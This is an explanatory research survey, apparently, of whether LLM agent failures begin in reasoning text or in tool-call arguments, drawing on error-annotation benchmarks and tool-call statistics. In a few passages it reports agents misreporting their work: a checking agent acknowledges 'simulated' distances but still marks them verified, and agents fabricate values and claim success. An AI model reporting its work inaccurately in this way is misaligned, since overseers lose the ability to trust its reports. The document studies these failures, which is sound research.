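# Where AI agents go wrong: errors in reasoning text and errors in action arguments

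## What are the parts of an agent's step, and where can an error enter?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. The task might be to fix a fault in a code base, rebook a flight or look up figures on the web. The model outputs only text, so other software has to turn some of that text into operations, such as opening a file, running a command or changing a record. The model writes free text to work out what to do, and structured requests containing exact values, such as a file path or a customer number, which the software uses as written. Agents make mistakes in both kinds of text, so anyone who wants to catch the mistakes has to decide which kind to read more closely.

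*ReAct* (2022) prompted language models to write a "thought" before an action, and the loop of reasoning and acting is usually named after this paper. Most current agents still use some version of the loop.

### How one step comes about

A language model produces tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The reasoning text and the request to a tool are parts of the same sequence, usually in that order, and special markers show where the request begins. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) uses this layout to label every token in a run as "reasoning" or "action". The free text forms the reasoning span, and the function name with its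 arguments forms the action span. These labels show which span a wrong token is in, but not what caused it.

The structured request is a tool call, and the software that receives it is the harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness parses the call, runs the operation and returns the result as more text. One turn of this loop, from reasoning text through tool call to result, is a step, and the full record of a run's steps is its trajectory. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, represent a trajectory as a list of triples of a thought, an action and a result, $(t_1, a_1, r_1), \ldots, (t_n, a_n, r_n)$.

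Before any of this starts, the harness has to give the model a list of the available tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which declares the tool's arguments and their permitted types. Here is an entry for a simple editing tool:

```json
{
  "name": "edit_file",
  "description": "Replace one piece of text in a file",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
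      "path":    {"type": "string"},
      "old_str": {"type": "string"},
      "new_str": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["path", "old_str", "new_str"]
  }
}
```

And here is a call that fits it:

```json
{
  "name": "edit_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "src/payments/client.py",
    "old_str": "TIMEOUT = 30",
    "new_str": "TIMEOUT = 60"
  }
}
```

The tool name is `edit_file`, and the three values under `arguments` are the action arguments. Real calls look much the same. For example, the editing call in Anthropic's *Text editor tool* also has a path, an old string and a new string. The schema accepts any string as the path.

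After the call, the conversation grows. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent appends the model's reasoning, the call and its output to the prompt, so that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A false sentence at step 2 is therefore still part of the input at step 20, unless the harness has meanwhile replaced the history with a shorter version, as Codex does when the conversation gets too long. (That replacement is one more place where a fact can go missing.)

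According to Hugging Face's *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b can write two kinds of free text before a call: a chain of thought and a "preamble" intended for the user. People who read trajectories later may not see all of a model's reasoning. In Bolin's example, OpenAI's servers return the reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block. An error that seems to begin in the call may therefore have begun in reasoning that the log omits.

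### One edit, five failures

Suppose an agent is working in the repository of an online shop, the folder tree that contains the shop's source code. Its task is to make the shop wait 60 seconds for a bank's reply instead of 30. The value is in `src/payments/client.py`, and the call above is correct. But the repository also contains an old file from an earlier version, `src/payment/client.py`, without the "s". The old file has the same line, but the program never loads that file.

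The agent may believe something false about the repository. A belief here is a written or implied statement that later text relies on. For example, early in the run the agent lists the folders, sees `src/payment`, and writes that the shop's payment code is there, without checking which folder the program loads. It makes no further errors after that. It picks the file that fits its false belief and writes the path correctly.

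An agent can also have the right facts and still choose badly. For example, it may read the start-up code and correctly note that the program loads `src/payments`, but decide to edit the old copy because that file is shorter and easier to change.

An error can also enter in the action's arguments when the reasoning text gets both the facts and the choice right. For example, the reasoning text may end with a plan to edit `src/payments/client.py`, but the call that follows contains `src/payment/client.py`, without the "s". This is a copying error, because the correct path was in the context a few tokens earlier. Such errors happen partly because of how text is divided into tokens.

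An agent's call can also contain a syntax error. For example, the agent might add a comment to the new line by writing `"new_str": "TIMEOUT = 60  # for "slow" banks"`. An unescaped quotation mark ends a JSON string, so the parser stops before the word "slow" and the harness has no call to run. This mistake is easier to make in some formats, such as the one in the Codex example, where the arguments are JSON text inside another JSON string and every inner quotation mark needs a backslash. Software can prevent many of these errors by enforcing the format while the model writes.

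Last, the harness can introduce an error even when the model makes none. The harness puts a working folder in front of every relative path the model writes. If it uses a folder from an earlier session, a correct path leads to an edit in a stale copy of the repository.

| What goes wrong | Where it begins | What the tool receives | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Reasoning text, perhaps several steps earlier | Path of the old copy | "Edit applied" |
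| Wrong choice of file | Reasoning text of this step | Path of the old copy | "Edit applied" |
| Slip in the path | The argument | Path of the old copy | "Edit applied" |
| Malformed JSON | The syntax of the call | Nothing | A parsing error |
| Altered command | The harness | Right file name, wrong folder in front | "Edit applied" |

The false belief, the wrong choice and the slip all produce the same tool call, character for character, so checking the call alone cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires the reasoning text, and identifying the false belief also requires knowing what the repository contains.

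It can also be unclear whether an error comes from the model or the harness. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case in which vLLM, a program that serves language models, failed to parse syntactically correct tool calls. The parser required call IDs in one format, but the model, Kimi K2, sometimes wrote them in another. It tended to do so when a malformed conversation history led it to. One could blame the parser, the model or the software that built the history.

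### Rejected calls and silent errors

A malformed call is useful in one respect, because it fails immediately and the model receives the reason. It is a rejected call, meaning that the harness or the environment refuses it with an error message. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes how the application returns a result with an error flag and a text such as "Missing required 'location' parameter", after which the model can try again with the missing parameter included.

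The edit to the old copy is a silent argument error because the tool accepts the wrong value, carries out the call and reports success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which an agent passed a made-up placeholder path, `path_to_local_copy`, to a tool that then reported success. That value is also a fabricated argument, since nothing in the context supported it.

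Whether a wrong path ends in a rejection or in silence depends on the environment as much as on the mistake. If somebody had deleted the old payment folder last week, the same three calls would each have come back with "file not found". Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, give a definition that makes this exact. Let $\phi(a)$ be the set of conditions that an action $a$ takes for granted, such as "this path exists". Let $\psi(p, s)$ be a test of whether condition $p$ holds in the current state $s$ of the workspace. The faults in the call are then

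$$H(a, s) = \{\, p \in \phi(a) : \psi(p, s) = \text{false} \,\}$$

and the call counts as "hallucinated" if this set has anything in it. With the old folder gone, the set contains the missing path. With the old folder in place, the path exists, the line `TIMEOUT = 30` is there to replace, and the set is empty. The call passes, and the shop still gives up on the bank after 30 seconds. Shan and colleagues leave such cases out on purpose, because they want faults that software can check before the call runs.

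### Where an error begins and where it shows

An error originates at the earliest point where the run goes wrong, but people may not notice it until much later. This is partly because, as *ReAct* points out, a thought does not affect the outside world and so brings back no feedback. An agent can wrongly write that the payment code is in `src/payment` and get no error message until it makes a call. Mistakes in reasoning therefore tend to show up in calls and results, and a list of error messages will make the calls look like the source.

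*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three steps in each failed run: the step with the error that determined the failure, the step after which the agent never recovers, and the step at which an outward sign first appears. In its example run, these are steps 4, 7 and 14. The agent had three steps in which it might still have recovered, then worked for seven more before a check exposed the problem.

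*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service run that shows the same gap with real arguments. An airline's rules require one cabin class for all flights in a booking. At step 25 the agent, running on Qwen3-Max, offers the customer an upgrade of the outbound flight alone. At step 27 it sends a booking call with `business` as the cabin, the system charges both flights at the business rate, and the payment fails. The agent treats this as a payment problem and tries one payment method after another. The log therefore shows a string of failed payments, although the mistake was the offer the agent made to the customer at step 25.

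A wrong argument can also cause an error in later reasoning text. After the agent gives the wrong path, the tool returns "Edit applied", and the agent writes that the timeout is now 60 seconds. Someone who starts reading at that sentence would call this false belief a reasoning error, although it came from the wrong path.

### Why one wrong path gets different labels

Researchers who sort errors into types differ on what a label refers to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists incorrect arguments among the symptoms of a reasoning error. Shan and colleagues examine only calls and their arguments, so they treat a path that does not exist as an error in the call, whatever the agent's reasoning was. Both choices are defensible, but the first would label all three edits to the old copy as reasoning errors, and the second would label all three as tool-call errors if the folder had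 been deleted.

Finer schemes don't remove the difficulty. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by where they appear, with separate types for an action that contradicts the reasoning, an incorrect tool call and an error during execution. A one-letter slip that leads to "file not found" could fit any of the three. Qi and colleagues also record the phase in which a mismatch appears. Their checklist counts relying on a fact that is nowhere in the history as a reasoning error, and planning one thing but doing another as an action error. This separates the false belief from the slip if the annotator has the reasoning text to compare with the action.

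The label also depends on how far back the annotator traces the error. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators start from the failing test and trace back, step by step, through the decisions that led to it. Using that paper's labels, an annotator who stops at the edit to the old copy would choose "mislocalized edits", and one who goes back to the unchecked belief would choose "incorrect hypotheses".

A classification scheme may also lack a category for a particular error. Wang and colleagues sort the origins of errors into seven categories, including wrong decisions, fabrications, misread observations and interface faults. None is specifically for copying errors, so a count based on these categories can't show how common they are.

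Two studies come closer to treating text and call separately. Bouzenia and Pradel ask whether each action follows from the thought just before it. That test would catch the slip but miss the false belief and the bad choice, because in those cases the call does exactly what the text proposed. In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), annotators separately mark the thought, the choice of tool and the tool's input as correct or incorrect. They also repair a faulty step before the model continues, which keeps one step's mistake from causing errors in the next. Within a step, though, a false thought can still produce a wrong input, and the annotator may well mark both as incorrect.

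### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Where do agents go wrong?" can mean at least three things: where errors are most frequent, where they begin, or which errors cause the task to fail. The answers can differ, even for a single run.

The shop's agent could send eight malformed calls, correct each one on the next try, and still fail the task solely because of its false belief about the old folder. There would be far more errors in its calls than in its reasoning, but only the reasoning error would cause the failure. Another agent's reasoning text could be full of small false statements that nothing depends on, and the agent could then delete the wrong customer's record because of one mistyped digit.

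Studies also need a rule for counting errors. If the agent edits the old copy, tests it and edits it again, that could count as three errors or as one mistaken belief behind three actions. Qi and colleagues group errors that violate the same fact or instruction to avoid counting one mistake repeatedly. A study that counts faulty calls has no reason to group them this way.

Papers use different rules to decide which error was decisive. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) prompts a labelling model to find the first point where the run diverges from what an ideal agent would have done. Bi and colleagues look for the failure whose later effects best explain the bad outcome, which may not be the first failure. Qi and colleagues call an error decisive if replacing that step's action with a correct one would have turned failure into success, assuming that everything before it stayed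 the same and everything after it went well. They then choose the earliest such step. Their annotators judge this by reading the trajectory, without rerunning the agent.

Suppose the false belief appears in the reasoning text at step 2, alongside a harmless call that lists some folders, and the bad edit comes at step 5. Under the rule of first divergence, the error is in the reasoning text at step 2. The counterfactual rule, taken literally, only involves replacing actions. Since the folder listing didn't need replacing, the error under this rule is at step 5, where the visible fault is a wrong path in a tool call.

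## When a run fails, is the decisive error in the reasoning or in the action?

The decisive error is usually in the reasoning, according to people who have labelled failed runs. The best evidence is TrajErrBench, a set of 486 failed runs that Qi and colleagues published in August 2026 with TrajDebug, their method for finding decisive errors automatically. Annotators placed the decisive error in the reasoning phase in about 60% of the runs, and in the action phase in 6% of the customer-service runs and 13% of the coding runs. However, "action" is a narrow category in their scheme, and some wrong arguments are classed as "reasoning" errors.

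### How annotators labelled 486 failed runs

The runs include 400 from τ²-Bench, where an agent talks with airline or shop customers and changes their records. These runs used DeepSeek-Reasoner, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, and averaged 29 steps. The other 86 come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent has to change a large code repository so that a set of tests passes. They used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and averaged 120 steps.

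Three annotators read each failed run and looked for the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. They could see the unmet database conditions or the failing tests. They could also see the guesses of three language models, which may have made their answers somewhat more alike. A label was kept if at least two annotators agreed. The annotators also recorded the phase in which the error surfaced, an idea that Qi and colleagues took partly from TRAIL, a 2025 collection of 148 annotated agent traces.

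| Phase of the decisive error | τ²-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 60.7% | 57.1% |
| Planning | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Observation | 13.5% | none |
| Action | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| Verification | 4.8% | 14.3% |

Agents also plan in free text, so planning errors can be grouped with reasoning errors. Together they make up about three quarters of the decisive errors in both sets.

The percentages in the coding column are consistent with a total of 77 runs with an agreed phase, 10 of which had their decisive error in the action phase. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the action share is about 7% to 22%, so the apparent difference between coding and customer service could be partly chance.

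The annotators agreed well on τ²-Bench but much less on the coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Qi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the decisive step, kappa was 0.91 on τ²-Bench and 0.67 on SWE-Bench Pro. For the phase, which is the label that matters here, it was 0.73 on τ²-Bench and 0.42 on SWE-Bench Pro. Two annotators of the same coding run named the same phase only 62% of the time. The coding figures also leave out the most ambiguous cases, because the team dropped the 24 runs, out of 110 annotated, in which no two annotators had chosen the same step.

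A failed run usually contains many mistakes besides the decisive one. In a pilot on 50 failed runs from two older benchmarks, annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, counting only those that all three annotators marked. Excluding the one decisive error in each run leaves 331. The agents later corrected 62% of these, and another 7% had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that nothing depended on. The remaining 31%, about two per run, were never corrected, so choosing one error as decisive is partly a matter of convention.

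The closest thing to a test of these judgments is an experiment in which the model GLM-5.1 retried failed tasks with a hint about where it had gone wrong. When the hint pointed to the step that TrajDebug had chosen, overall success rose from 78% to 88% on airline tasks, from 84% to 93% on retail tasks and from 72% to 80% on a sample of coding tasks. When it pointed to a step chosen with a simple prompt, success was two to three points lower in each case. Finding the right step therefore seems to help a little, but much of the rise may come from having any hint or from the second attempt itself, because the experiment did not include retries without a hint.

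### Where a wrong argument ends up in these labels

The checklist behind the phases has four tags for the action phase:

- a forbidden action;
- an unsuitable tool, or an action that departs from the plan just stated;
- a call that breaks the schema;
- actions in the wrong order.

No tag covers a well-formed call with a wrong value, so annotators have to classify the call by what produced the value. If the agent misquoted a figure from an earlier result and based its decision on the misquoted figure, the tag is "wrong choice", under reasoning. If it relied on a fact that appears nowhere in the history, the tag is a missing assumption check, also under reasoning. If it meant one record on the screen and picked another, the tag is a grounding failure, under observation. A wrong value counts as an action error mainly when the call departs from the reasoning text, as with the slip in the shop's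 path.

The airline run described earlier is an example. The booking call requested business class but gave the economy price for the return flight. That argument was clearly wrong, and it led to a $725 charge that the customer's gift card could not cover. TrajDebug grouped this error with the agent's earlier offer to upgrade one flight alone and labelled the whole episode a planning error, treating the impossible plan as the cause of the wrong price. The grouping makes sense if the aim is to explain the failure, but it means that the 6.1% can't be used to estimate how many failed runs contain a harmful wrong argument.

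On τ²-Bench, 22.2% of the decisive errors have the wrong-choice tag. If all of them were really argument errors, the action share would rise to 28%, and reasoning and planning would still hold 53%. Action would come out ahead only if all the missing assumption checks, another 14.5%, were also counted as action errors. This is very unlikely, because the checklist reserves "wrong choice" for steps in which the agent makes an explicit decision and cites evidence for it, so the wrong value is already in the text when the agent writes the call.

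The same exercise is less reassuring for code, where wrong choices make up 40.7% of the decisive errors. Counting them all as action errors would make action errors more than half of the total. But Qi and colleagues describe these cases as choosing the wrong way to implement a change, which is hard to see as an error in an action's arguments. An agent that edits the wrong function because it misunderstood the program has made a reasoning error, even though it shows up as a wrong string in an editing call.

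"Reasoning phase" also differs slightly in meaning from "reasoning text". The phase describes a kind of mistake, such as a bad inference, and annotators could assign it to a private thought, a message to the customer or a tool call. Where a log has only a summary of the model's thinking, they have to work out the phase from what the agent did next.

### Where errors enter in multi-agent runs

Wang and colleagues traced errors further back in a November 2026 study of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several models with different roles pass messages to each other. Of these, 29 come from Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a coder and other agents, and 59 from CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team for each question. The remaining seven are a mixture. For each run, the annotator recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, what kind of fault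 it was, and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

| Kind of fault at the origin | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or argument | 25 | 26% |
| Observation misread or dropped | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
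| Fault in an external system | 1 | 1% |

When an error enters a run is weak evidence of whether a tool call was faulty, because an agent can form a false belief while carrying out a call. In another of their counts, the fault entered while the agent was carrying out an operation in 34 runs and while it was deliberating in 24. In 26 of the 34, the first thing to go wrong was the agent's understanding of the task, such as its plan or its belief about what a web page showed. Only six began in the interface between the agent and its tools.

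The fabrications are harder to classify. Some are facts that an agent asserted in its reasoning text without looking them up, and others are placeholder values that it passed to a tool as arguments, such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY`. So about a quarter of the origins could be in either the reasoning or the action.

These results depend on labels assigned by Claude, with a separate instance annotating each run under a written protocol of 38 fields. Wang and colleagues have no figure for agreement with human annotators, and they would not be surprised if a human check changed some of the labels for the kind of fault. Qi and colleagues' results give reason for caution about any such labels. They asked seven leading models to name the decisive step from the run alone, and the best of them matched the human label in 52.5% of τ²-Bench runs and 17.4% of SWE-Bench Pro runs. Their test was harder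 in one respect, because the prompts cut long runs short, whereas Claude read each of the 95 runs in full.

Claude's labels can be partly checked against human judgment, because 88 of the runs come from Who&When, a collection in which people had already marked the decisive step. Claude placed the origin of the error at the same step in 40 runs, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later one in 11. Where Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or the list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the step that people had marked acted on it. The two rules in the shop example differ in the same way. This pattern suggests that tracing errors further back would change some labels from action to reasoning, and few from reasoning to action.

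The two studies seem to differ on timing. In the 88 runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through, but decisive errors in TrajErrBench tend to come in the middle or later. The definitions explain part of this difference, and so do the tasks, because agents in τ²-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro spend many steps questioning a customer or exploring a repository before they commit to anything.

### Symptoms that look like action errors

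To see how well symptoms predict origins, Wang and colleagues also labelled each run with MAST, an established taxonomy of multi-agent failures. One MAST category, a mismatch between reasoning and action, applied to 43 runs. The origin was a wrong decision in 18 of these runs and a fabrication in 15. Runs had nearly three MAST labels on average, so the mismatch may often have been a separate, later event. Either way, someone who sorted these runs by symptom would have attributed the failures to the step from reasoning to action, although most had begun before it.

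The label "incorrect verification" was just as uninformative. It covered 44 runs whose errors had five kinds of origin, including wrong decisions, fabrications and handoffs that gave the team the wrong task. In every run, a checker approved something it should not have, but what it should have checked varied from run to run.

Of the 95 runs, 68 (72%) contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the error first occurred. In 60 of the 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on regardless. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

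Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by replanning or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the false belief or faulty plan. The agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had led to the last one, so they repeated the same loop in another form.

This is fairly strong evidence that bad beliefs matter more than bad calls in these systems, but the systems are unusual. In 12 of the 59 CaptainAgent runs, the fault entered before work began, mostly because the manager had given its team a garbled or different question. A single agent has no manager to do this. Still, only eight of the 95 origins count as coordination faults, and leaving them out raises the share of wrong decisions from 42% to 46%. The difference between the two main systems is much larger. Fabrications were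 the origin in 39% of CaptainAgent runs and 7% of Magentic-One runs. (More than half of the Magentic-One runs also ended with an answer that the harness had supplied after a crash.)

Early errors, at least, aren't limited to teams of agents. Wang and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues on coding agents. Across 1,794 annotated runs, the first error also typically came early, and its symptoms appeared much later.

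These runs can't show how much damage a wrong argument does to real records. Most of the tasks were questions to answer, and in 92 of the runs no action affected a shared or outside system. One mistyped customer number can ruin a run in which an agent edits a database, but is unlikely to ruin one in which the agent only searches the web. τ²-Bench tests this better because its agents do change records, and even there the action share was 6%.

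### Research agents and household agents

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the web at length to answer a difficult question. This team, which is different from the one behind the 95 runs, collected 2,790 runs by giving 465 tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under two agent frameworks. They labelled errors by span rather than by step, where a span is a stretch of work with one local aim, such as finding a source or comparing candidates. Models proposed the errors, and human experts confirmed or corrected them. The team then used 1,000 of the runs to build TELBench, a test set for programs that locate errors.

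Annotators marked 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent decided between candidates and 51.8% of spans in which it wrote its final answer. A research agent makes most of its search calls during retrieval, so this looks like clear evidence that the errors lie in the reasoning rather than the action.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The team counts a span as an error only if it introduces or builds on a wrong or unsupported judgment that affects the answer, so failed searches and tool noise don't count by themselves. A badly worded query that returns nothing useful is therefore not counted as a retrieval error, and if the agent then settles for a poor candidate, the error is counted under deciding. The spans also mix text with tool calls, so the figures can't separate errors in one from errors in the other. They do support the view that an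 agent can search badly for a while without harm, and that the harm comes when it commits to a candidate.

One of Wang and colleagues' cases is a question about a snooker match that had to meet a long list of conditions. In the first span, the agent treated the 2021 UK Championship final as a likely candidate before checking it against most of them. In the seventh, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most of the auditing methods tested on this run caught the error in the seventh span but missed the one in the first.

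Gaps in evidence were the most common type of error in the deep-research runs, but runs with them failed less often than runs with certain rarer errors, such as a skipped check or a search among the wrong candidates. Even among successful runs, 36.9% had at least one error span.

Action errors played the smallest role in a study of simulated household robots. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave models a long history of events in a home and then a task that depended on it, such as fetching a book that had since been moved from the bed to the desk. Of the 400 GPT-5.4-mini failures they examined, 61.3% began when the model acted on a memory that the history contradicted. In most of the rest, the model failed to draw the right conclusion from the history. Action errors were uncommon in all four groups of tasks.

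Here too, the number of action errors depends largely on the definition. Liang and colleagues count an error as an action error only if the agent has chosen the right object and place but gets the sequence of actions wrong, for instance by failing to open a drawer before putting something in. Going to the bed for the book is a memory error. The equivalent in a tool-using agent would be a call with an outdated path, which a study of tool calls would count as a wrong argument. The robots also choose from a fixed set of actions, so they have fewer chances to misspell anything.

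But this study, unlike the others, intervened on the suspected cause. The team gave GPT-5.4-mini an external memory that tracked where things were and what had happened, while the same model still wrote the actions. Its average success rate rose from 35.3% to 58.9%, so more than a third of the failures went away. This is direct evidence that many of the failures began before the model wrote an action, however one classifies them.

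### Designs that separate the text from the call

Unlike these studies, ToolComp (Nath et al., January 2025) labels the reasoning text and the arguments separately. It marks the thought, tool and input each as correct or incorrect, which allows eight combinations. The most interesting is a correct thought and a correct tool with an incorrect input, because the error then almost certainly began in the arguments.

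The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of models. Its steps came from FireFunction-V1, an open model from 2024, and its tasks were questions to be answered with tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a stock price lookup. It also can't be used to identify decisive errors, because annotators corrected each faulty step before it could make a run fail.

One experiment by Nath and colleagues bears on how useful the finer labels are. They trained small reward models, which score the steps of a run, on synthetic runs that GPT-4o had labelled in the same way. They then used the models to pick the best of 30 attempts at each task. The experiment varied whether the reward model learned from one verdict on each step or from separate verdicts on the step's parts, and whether it saw the tool's result.

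| What the reward model learned from | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Whole step, with the tool's result | 60.3% |
| Whole step, without the result | 55.4% |
| Separate parts, with the result | 49.5% |
| Separate parts, without the result | 45.7% |

The finer labels made results about ten points worse. Nath and colleagues suggest that verdicts on the parts may be noisy or too detailed, which fits the difficulty, described earlier, of separating a wrong input from the false thought behind it. The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might make better use of the detail. Including the tool's result improved results by four to five points, as one would expect if some wrong arguments look fine until the tool runs.

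A still finer method is to look for the individual token at which a run goes wrong. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest token at which the model leaves a correct path. Four language models each propose a token, and human annotators check the cases in which at least two of the four agree. The last step is to find a replacement token that brings the run back to a correct path.

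The method then measures how strongly the model preferred the wrong token. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit and written $\ell$. The difference between the scores of the wrong and the better token determines how much likelier the wrong one was:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{better}}, \qquad \frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{better}}} = e^{\Delta\ell}$$

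Tan and colleagues keep only cases where $\Delta\ell$ is above 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the better one. To map which earlier tokens pushed the model towards its mistake, they work backwards through its layers and divide $\Delta\ell$ among the input tokens. They found these maps informative for some failures but not for others.

The first half of the procedure matters more than the maps for deciding whether the error is in the reasoning text or the call. The three edits to the old payment file all end in the same call. If the agent only slipped when writing the path, the first wrong token is inside the argument, and changing it to `payments` repairs the run, but if the agent held a false belief, the first wrong token is in the reasoning text several steps earlier. Because the repair has to work in practice, the procedure actually tests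 the counterfactual, which the TrajErrBench annotators had to imagine.

Few failures satisfy the rule. The team's agent tasks came from GAIA2, a benchmark whose inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Of 300 failures by Qwen3-4B, a small model, 51 (17%) yielded a usable pair of tokens. On mathematics problems, with inputs of about 116 tokens, 41% did. Some failures have no single turning point, and in others the model is too weak to finish the task even after its mistake is corrected. The rule therefore favours failures that can be fixed by changing one token, such as a slip in an otherwise sound run. The share of the 51 wrong tokens that were inside tool calls would probably be too high an estimate for GAIA2 failures in general.

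## How often are the arguments of tool calls wrong, and which ones?

In the largest count so far, about 8% of coding agents' tool calls relied on something false about their environment, such as a file that did not exist. Shan and colleagues made this count as groundwork for StateMirror, a program that checks calls before they run. These faults were only slightly more common in failed runs than in successful ones, so most probably don't decide whether a run succeeds. The count includes only faults that produced an error message. Wrong values that the environment accepts are much harder to count, and have been measured only a few times, in small or artificial tests.

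### A count of 120,801 calls

The runs come from a dataset that the company Nebius released in 2024, so the models are from that year or earlier. The dataset contains 80,036 attempts by SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, to resolve reported problems in Python repositories. Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one successful run per problem, which left 3,560 failed runs with 107,308 calls and 838 successful runs with 13,493 calls.

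The researchers looked for calls that relied on a false assumption among the commands that had ended in an error and the editor commands that the harness had refused. Two researchers compared each candidate with the state of the workspace just before the call, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 such calls, or 7.9% of all calls. About half were failed commands and the rest were refused editor commands.

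| What the call wrongly took for granted | Share of the 9,595 | Per 100 calls in failed runs | Per 100 calls in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path given to the editor | 36.2% | 2.93 | 2.37 |
| A Python module or package to import | 24.5% | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| A name or function inside Python code | 17.5% | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| The tool's schema | 12.7% | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| A path or working folder in a command | 7.2% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
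| The state of the editor, such as which file is open | 2.0% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| All kinds | 100% | 8.16 | 6.19 |

(The table omits four calls that assumed the wrong version of some software.)

Wrong paths and folders make up 43.3% of the wrong arguments, and wrong Python names and packages make up 41.9%. In one Python case, the agent imported `env` from a module that contains only `Env`, and in another it imported `textual.src` although the folder is `src/textual`. The Python cases count as argument errors only in a loose sense, because the wrong name is often inside a script that the agent wrote and then ran. Without the Python cases, the error rate would be 4.6% of calls.

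Schema errors are easier to recognise. One agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file with `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200`. The tool accepts a search term followed by an optional file name, so it looked for a file called `100`.

Shan and colleagues recorded which assumption was false but not where it came from, so the 36.2% for editor paths can't be read as a rate of copying errors.

### Why failed runs contain more of these errors

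These errors make up 8.2% of calls in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones, and about a third of the successful runs contain at least one, which suggests that they don't usually ruin a run.

Half of that two-point gap comes from a few unusual runs. All 1,220 schema errors occurred in 101 runs, an average of 12 per run, and nearly all were in failed runs. Without schema errors, the rates are 7.0% and 6.1%. In those 101 runs, the agent seems to have kept sending a malformed call. Bad calls and failure do go together here, but the agent may have repeated the call because it was already lost.

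The difference looks larger when one counts runs instead of calls, since 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones had at least one confirmed error. But failed runs averaged 30.1 calls and successful runs 16.1, so failed runs had nearly twice as many chances to go wrong. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Of the successful runs, 67.7% got through about 16 calls without one of these errors. If the chance per call stayed the same, the share of 30-call runs with at least one would be

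$$1 - 0.677^{\,30.1/16.1} \approx 0.52$$

That is more than the 46.6% observed, so run length alone could account for the difference. The calculation uses average lengths and ignores that some repositories are more confusing than others. Shan and colleagues found the same pattern among problems that had both a failed and a successful run, which makes harder tasks a less likely explanation but doesn't remove the effect of length.

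The length of a run is also partly a result of errors, because an agent needs extra steps to recover from a bad call. An agent that is stuck for some other reason will also keep going and make more errors of every kind. Newer agents still tend to make more calls when they fail. In *TensorBench* (2026), a set of coding tasks, Claude 4.6 averaged 46 calls when it succeeded and 60 when it failed, while Gemini 3.1 averaged 66 and 115. Only Claude 4.7 averaged the same number in both cases, 69.

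Of the failed runs, 53.4% contained no confirmed error of this kind, so unless the screening missed many, these errors could explain at most 46.6% of the failures.

### What it costs to recover

To measure how much extra work these errors cause, Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 episodes, each lasting from the first bad call until the agent got the intended command to work. They left out refused editor commands because agents rarely send the same one again, so they have no estimate for the most common error, a wrong path in the editor.

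Agents recovered in 1,120 of the episodes (69.7%), taking a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30.3%, they never got the command to work and failed the task after a median of 18 more steps.

These abandoned episodes are the best evidence in the data that some visible errors do lasting harm, but they are weak evidence. An agent can sensibly give up on a command it doesn't need, such as an optional test script. About 86% of all runs with a confirmed error failed, partly because the sample has four times as many failed runs as successful ones. Most abandoned episodes would therefore have ended in failure even if giving up had done no harm.

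To test how these errors affect outcomes, Shan and colleagues took 79 runs by a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, in which StateMirror had flagged a call. They replayed each run up to that call, but had the software block the call and tell the agent what was wrong. The agents finished 16% faster on average but solved 48 of the 79 tasks, the same number as before. This suggests that the errors mostly waste time, though an experiment this small could have missed a modest increase in the number of tasks solved.

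### Rates for newer agents

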